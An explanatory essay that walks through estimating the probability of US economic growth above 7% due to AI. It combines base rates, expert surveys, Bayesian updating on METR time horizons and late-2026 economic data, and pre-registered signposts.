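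To turn comparisons into a probability, a forecaster can count. The years from 1950 to 2024 contain 15 five-year periods, and US growth didn't average more than 7% in any of them. Zero out of 15 doesn't mean that the chance is zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases:

(0 + 1) ÷ (15 + 2) ≈ 6%

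Starting the count in 1930 raises the answer to about 10%, because war production pushed growth far above 7% in the early 1940s. Counting technologies instead of periods raises it to 17%. Steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers make four cases with no successes, for which the rule gives one in six. Most of that 17% comes from the formula, since four cases contain very little information.

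A forecaster who picks a comparison after seeing the number each one gives can get almost any forecast they like. A better method is to choose several comparisons first and then accept the range they give, which here is 6% to 17%.

### Splitting the question

A second way to calibrate the forecast is to divide the question into parts that are easier to think about. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s under that scenario was 7.0%, which amounts to a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 1.4%, which is the rapid scenario's contribution to the overall chance of growth above 7%.

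| Chance of rapid progress | Chance of growth above 7% if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 14% | 40% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |

Someone who is far more optimistic than the economists about AI, but agrees with them about its effects, reaches only 5%. Someone who shares their view of AI but expects growth to respond much more strongly reaches 5.6%. A forecast of 20% requires both the greater optimism about AI and the stronger growth response.

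The 1.4% is also incomplete because it counts only a rapid scenario that arrives by the end of 2030. AI that arrives in 2036 could still produce fast growth by 2045. If there is a 26% chance of such a later arrival, with the same 10% chance of fast growth afterwards, this adds 2.6 percentage points, nearly twice the survey scenario's contribution. If there is also a 1% chance of fast growth for some other reason in the remaining 60% of cases, the total is 4.6%.

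A forecaster doing this in March 2026, when the survey came out, would know that forecasters had been underestimating AI. She might therefore give rapid progress a 30% chance by 2030 and a further 30% chance by 2040.

To estimate how growth would respond to rapid AI progress, she consults both groups of experts. The AI experts' median forecast for late-2040s growth after rapid progress is 5.3%, and their 90th percentile is 9.3%. If their forecast follows a bell curve, these figures imply about a 29% chance of growth above 7%, compared with the economists' 10%. She trusts economists more on this question, so she gives their estimate twice the weight and settles on 16%.

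| Path | Chance | Chance of growth above 7% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress by 2030 | 30% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Rapid progress between 2031 and 2040 | 30% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Neither | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

Her 10% is within the range she got from the base rates, which is mildly reassuring. If the two methods had given 10% and 0.1%, she would have needed to find out why before going further.

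### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule is the rule for unbiased updating: multiply the old odds by the strength of the new evidence.

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is twice as likely in a transformative world as in an ordinary one raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the next piece of evidence is 0.7 times as likely in a transformative world, it lowers the odds to 1.4 to 9, or about 13%.

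Three results that each double the odds would take the forecaster from 10% to 47% if they are independent, but only to about 18% if they share a single cause, as the AI surprises in the 2022 tournament may have done. She also can't count the errors in forecasts before March 2026 as new evidence, because she already used them to raise her chance of rapid progress. The readings below all came later, so she hasn't counted them yet.

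### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes what may be the most widely shared measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

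Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be 12 hours or 62 hours.

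It is also unclear what a doubling means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units, as temperature does, so the shape of a line on a chart can't by itself show whether AI progress is speeding up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for the latest gains, which are all above 30 minutes, because difficulty in that range rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

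A bigger worry is that the gains may not extend to tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tasks of this kind. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

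Work inside AI companies seems much harder for AI models than METR's test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a common way of extrapolating METR's results. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, while the internal data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

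That gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from requests that nobody could have completed as written. If a fifth of requests are like that, no system can exceed 80%. Progress on real work has also been quick. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

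Suppose the forecaster decides that, compared with a future without rapid progress by 2040, METR's whole update, including the poor results on judgement, is three times as likely if rapid progress comes by 2030 and twice as likely if it comes in the 2030s. Her probability of rapid progress by 2030 then rises from 30% to 47%. But her probability of growth above 7% rises only from 10% to 13%, because she still thinks growth would probably stay below 7% even with rapid progress.

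Even if she were certain that rapid progress was coming, her forecast would rise only to 16%. Evidence about AI's abilities can't raise it further unless it also changes her mind about how the economy would respond, and for that she needs economic evidence.

### Economic readings from late 2026

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP, on American data centres and the equipment inside them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of the difference. The estimated effect rises to 0.6% if it includes the extra household spending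 from the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

These could be underestimates. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it from calm periods. But Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, used a different method, tracing the 2025 spending through the national accounts, and also found that imports offset much of it. They expect the services sold from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

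Furman's number measures demand. It would be about the same if the data centres turned out to be useless, so it hardly helps to show whether the economy is heading for 7% growth. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevão, 2026) similarly notes that GDP statistics include the huge spending on equipment but can miss improvements that spread to other industries.

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share was about 18% in late 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI very little or not at all.

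Adoption by firms is a better test than data centres, because fast growth requires firms to use AI for a large part of their work. AI is spreading at the pace one would expect of an important but ordinary technology. If it were already good at reorganising firms around itself, it should be spreading faster. But 2026 is nearly two decades before the period in question, so slow adoption today is only mild evidence against fast growth then.

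The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity, measured as output per hour, rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the average since late 2019, which is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement since 2019 comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI.

One year of productivity data can't distinguish between small differences in the underlying growth rate. Suppose that rate is 2.5% if 7% growth is coming and 2.0% if it isn't, and that a year's figure typically misses it by 1.2 points. A reading of 2.4% is then only about 1.05 times as likely in the first case. On average, it would take about 26 years of annual figures to produce evidence favoring one case by ten to one. If the gap were three points, one year would usually be enough. Productivity statistics would reveal a large change in growth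 quickly, so the present figures are strong evidence that one hasn't started, but they can't rule out one in the 2030s.

In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other studies make the cause less certain. Karger and colleagues cite Danish research that found similar declines but no strong link to whether an employer had adopted AI, and an American study in which employment in exposed sectors lagged but wages didn't fall. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI is having some effect on early-career workers, but that its overall effect on jobs is small and mixed.

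Even if AI explains the whole gap, firms may be hiring fewer beginners without producing much more. The same evidence would count for more in a forecast of employment, which it bears on directly.

### Combining the readings

The table shows ratios that three people might reasonably choose if each started from 10%. The numbers are judgements, and another reader could defend somewhat different ones.

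| Reading | Sceptic | Forecaster in the example | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Data centres' effect on GDP | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Business adoption | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Productivity | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Young workers' employment | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Combined ratio | 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Chance of growth above 7% | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The forecaster changed the estimate by three points in response to nine months of news, some of it spectacular. People who moved from 10% to 60% over the same period were either using a different kind of evidence or treating news about AI as direct evidence about GDP.

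Multiplying the five ratios assumes that the readings are independent, which isn't quite true. If firms adopt AI faster because it has improved, for example, the adoption reading partly repeats what METR measures. This overlap is a reason to keep the combined ratio nearer to 1 than the product of the five.

### Checking for contradictions and stating the extremes

Forecasters can catch some errors without knowing anything about AI. The chance of growth above 10% can't be larger than the chance of growth above 7%, and the chance of rapid progress by 2040 can't be smaller than the chance by 2030. People easily break these rules when they answer the questions on different days.

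A subtler check is whether possible revisions up and down balance out. Suppose the forecaster is at 13% and expects a report next month. She thinks there is a 40% chance that it will be encouraging, in which case she would move to 19%. To be consistent, she must be prepared to move to 9% if it isn't, because

0.40 × 19% + 0.60 × 9% = 13%

A forecaster should also give probabilities for the extremes, including the unpleasant ones, because a central forecast doesn't show them. When Karger and colleagues asked economists about growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, their central forecast was 3.5%, but their median 10th percentile was 1.0%. They thought growth below 1% was about as likely as growth above 7%, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

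The way researchers combine answers can also hide extremes. For 2025–2029, again with rapid progress, the median of the economists' 90th-percentile growth forecasts was 5.5%. When Karger and colleagues averaged the full distributions, which preserves disagreement, the 90th percentile rose to 6.4%. They also capped growth at 10% so that a few answers wouldn't dominate the average. The cap is sensible for measuring typical disagreement, but it makes forecasts of 11% and 30% indistinguishable. Anyone who takes explosive growth seriously needs to state a separate probability for it.

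### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

After an event, almost anyone can explain why it fits what they already believed. Writing down signposts beforehand makes this harder. A useful signpost has a date, a threshold and a probability for each of the two worlds. The forecaster, now at 13%, might choose these:

| Signpost | Chance if 7% growth is coming | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
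|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour productivity grows by more than 3.5% a year over 2027–2029 | 20% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| AI assists with more than 20% of US working hours in 2030 | 60% | 30% | 23% | 8% |
| METR's staff find AI-designed evaluations useful by the end of 2028 | 85% | 70% | 15% | 7% |

A productivity boom before 2030 would nearly triple her forecast, but the lack of one would barely lower it, because she doesn't expect a boom that soon whether or not AI eventually transforms the economy. The third signpost is whether AI learns to design useful evaluations. She expects it to, so success would raise her forecast only slightly, while failure would halve it.

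A signpost should name the data release that counts, because official figures are revised. For example, a signpost of 4% productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 would have been missed on the government's first estimate but met on the revised one. A signpost should also cover several years rather than one quarter.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) provides a good example of a forecast fixed in advance. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon of the best model at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours,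 close to her January median. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but her January forecast seems to have held up better than she expected in March.

Forecasts like Cotra's can also stand in for questions that nobody can score until 2050. A forecaster can give probabilities for adoption in 2027 or productivity in 2028 and calculate a Brier score when the answers arrive. Ranges are just as easy to check, since about six in ten outcomes should fall between a person's 20th and 80th percentiles. With only ten forecasts, a well-calibrated person could easily have four or eight outcomes in that range, so it takes dozens to learn much about someone's calibration.

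These proxies test only the parts of a long forecast that they resemble. In FRI's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views of risks by 2100. A perfect record of forecasting results on coding tests would show that the forecaster understands AI progress, which is the first half of the split question. Questions about how much firms gain from AI are better practice for the second half, but fewer people ask them.

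### Are the numbers too soft to use?

Many economists would object that a figure such as 13% is just an opinion expressed as a percentage. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Insurers can estimate the odds of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past economies in which machines outperformed people. A chain of guesses can also look more scientific than a single guess because it contains more arithmetic.

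The objection is partly right. The least reliable number in the example is the 16% chance of fast growth after rapid progress. The forecaster got it by averaging opinions of a kind that no one has ever tested against an outcome. If she had used 40% instead, her forecast in March would have been 24% rather than 10%. Care with the other steps can't remove that weakness, and a forecast as precise as 13.2% would be silly.

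A forecaster who refuses to give a number is still making a judgement about probability. Someone who turns down a 20 to 1 bet on the change happening, and has no other reason to refuse, is acting as if the chance is below about 5%. Even a rough number is better than a phrase, because people can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. In the early 1950s Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked colleagues what they had meant when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

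A range is often enough for a decision. The three people in the table above ended at 7%, 13% and 20%. All of them should accept a small bet at 20 to 1 if money would be worth as much to them after the change as it is now. A worker who would lose their wage needs only a 1% chance for the same bet to be worthwhile, so they should accept it too. At 9 to 1, the bet would need a 10% chance to break even, and the three would disagree about whether to take it. The estimate is then too uncertain to settle the decision, and it makes sense to keep the stake small or wait for one of the signposts.
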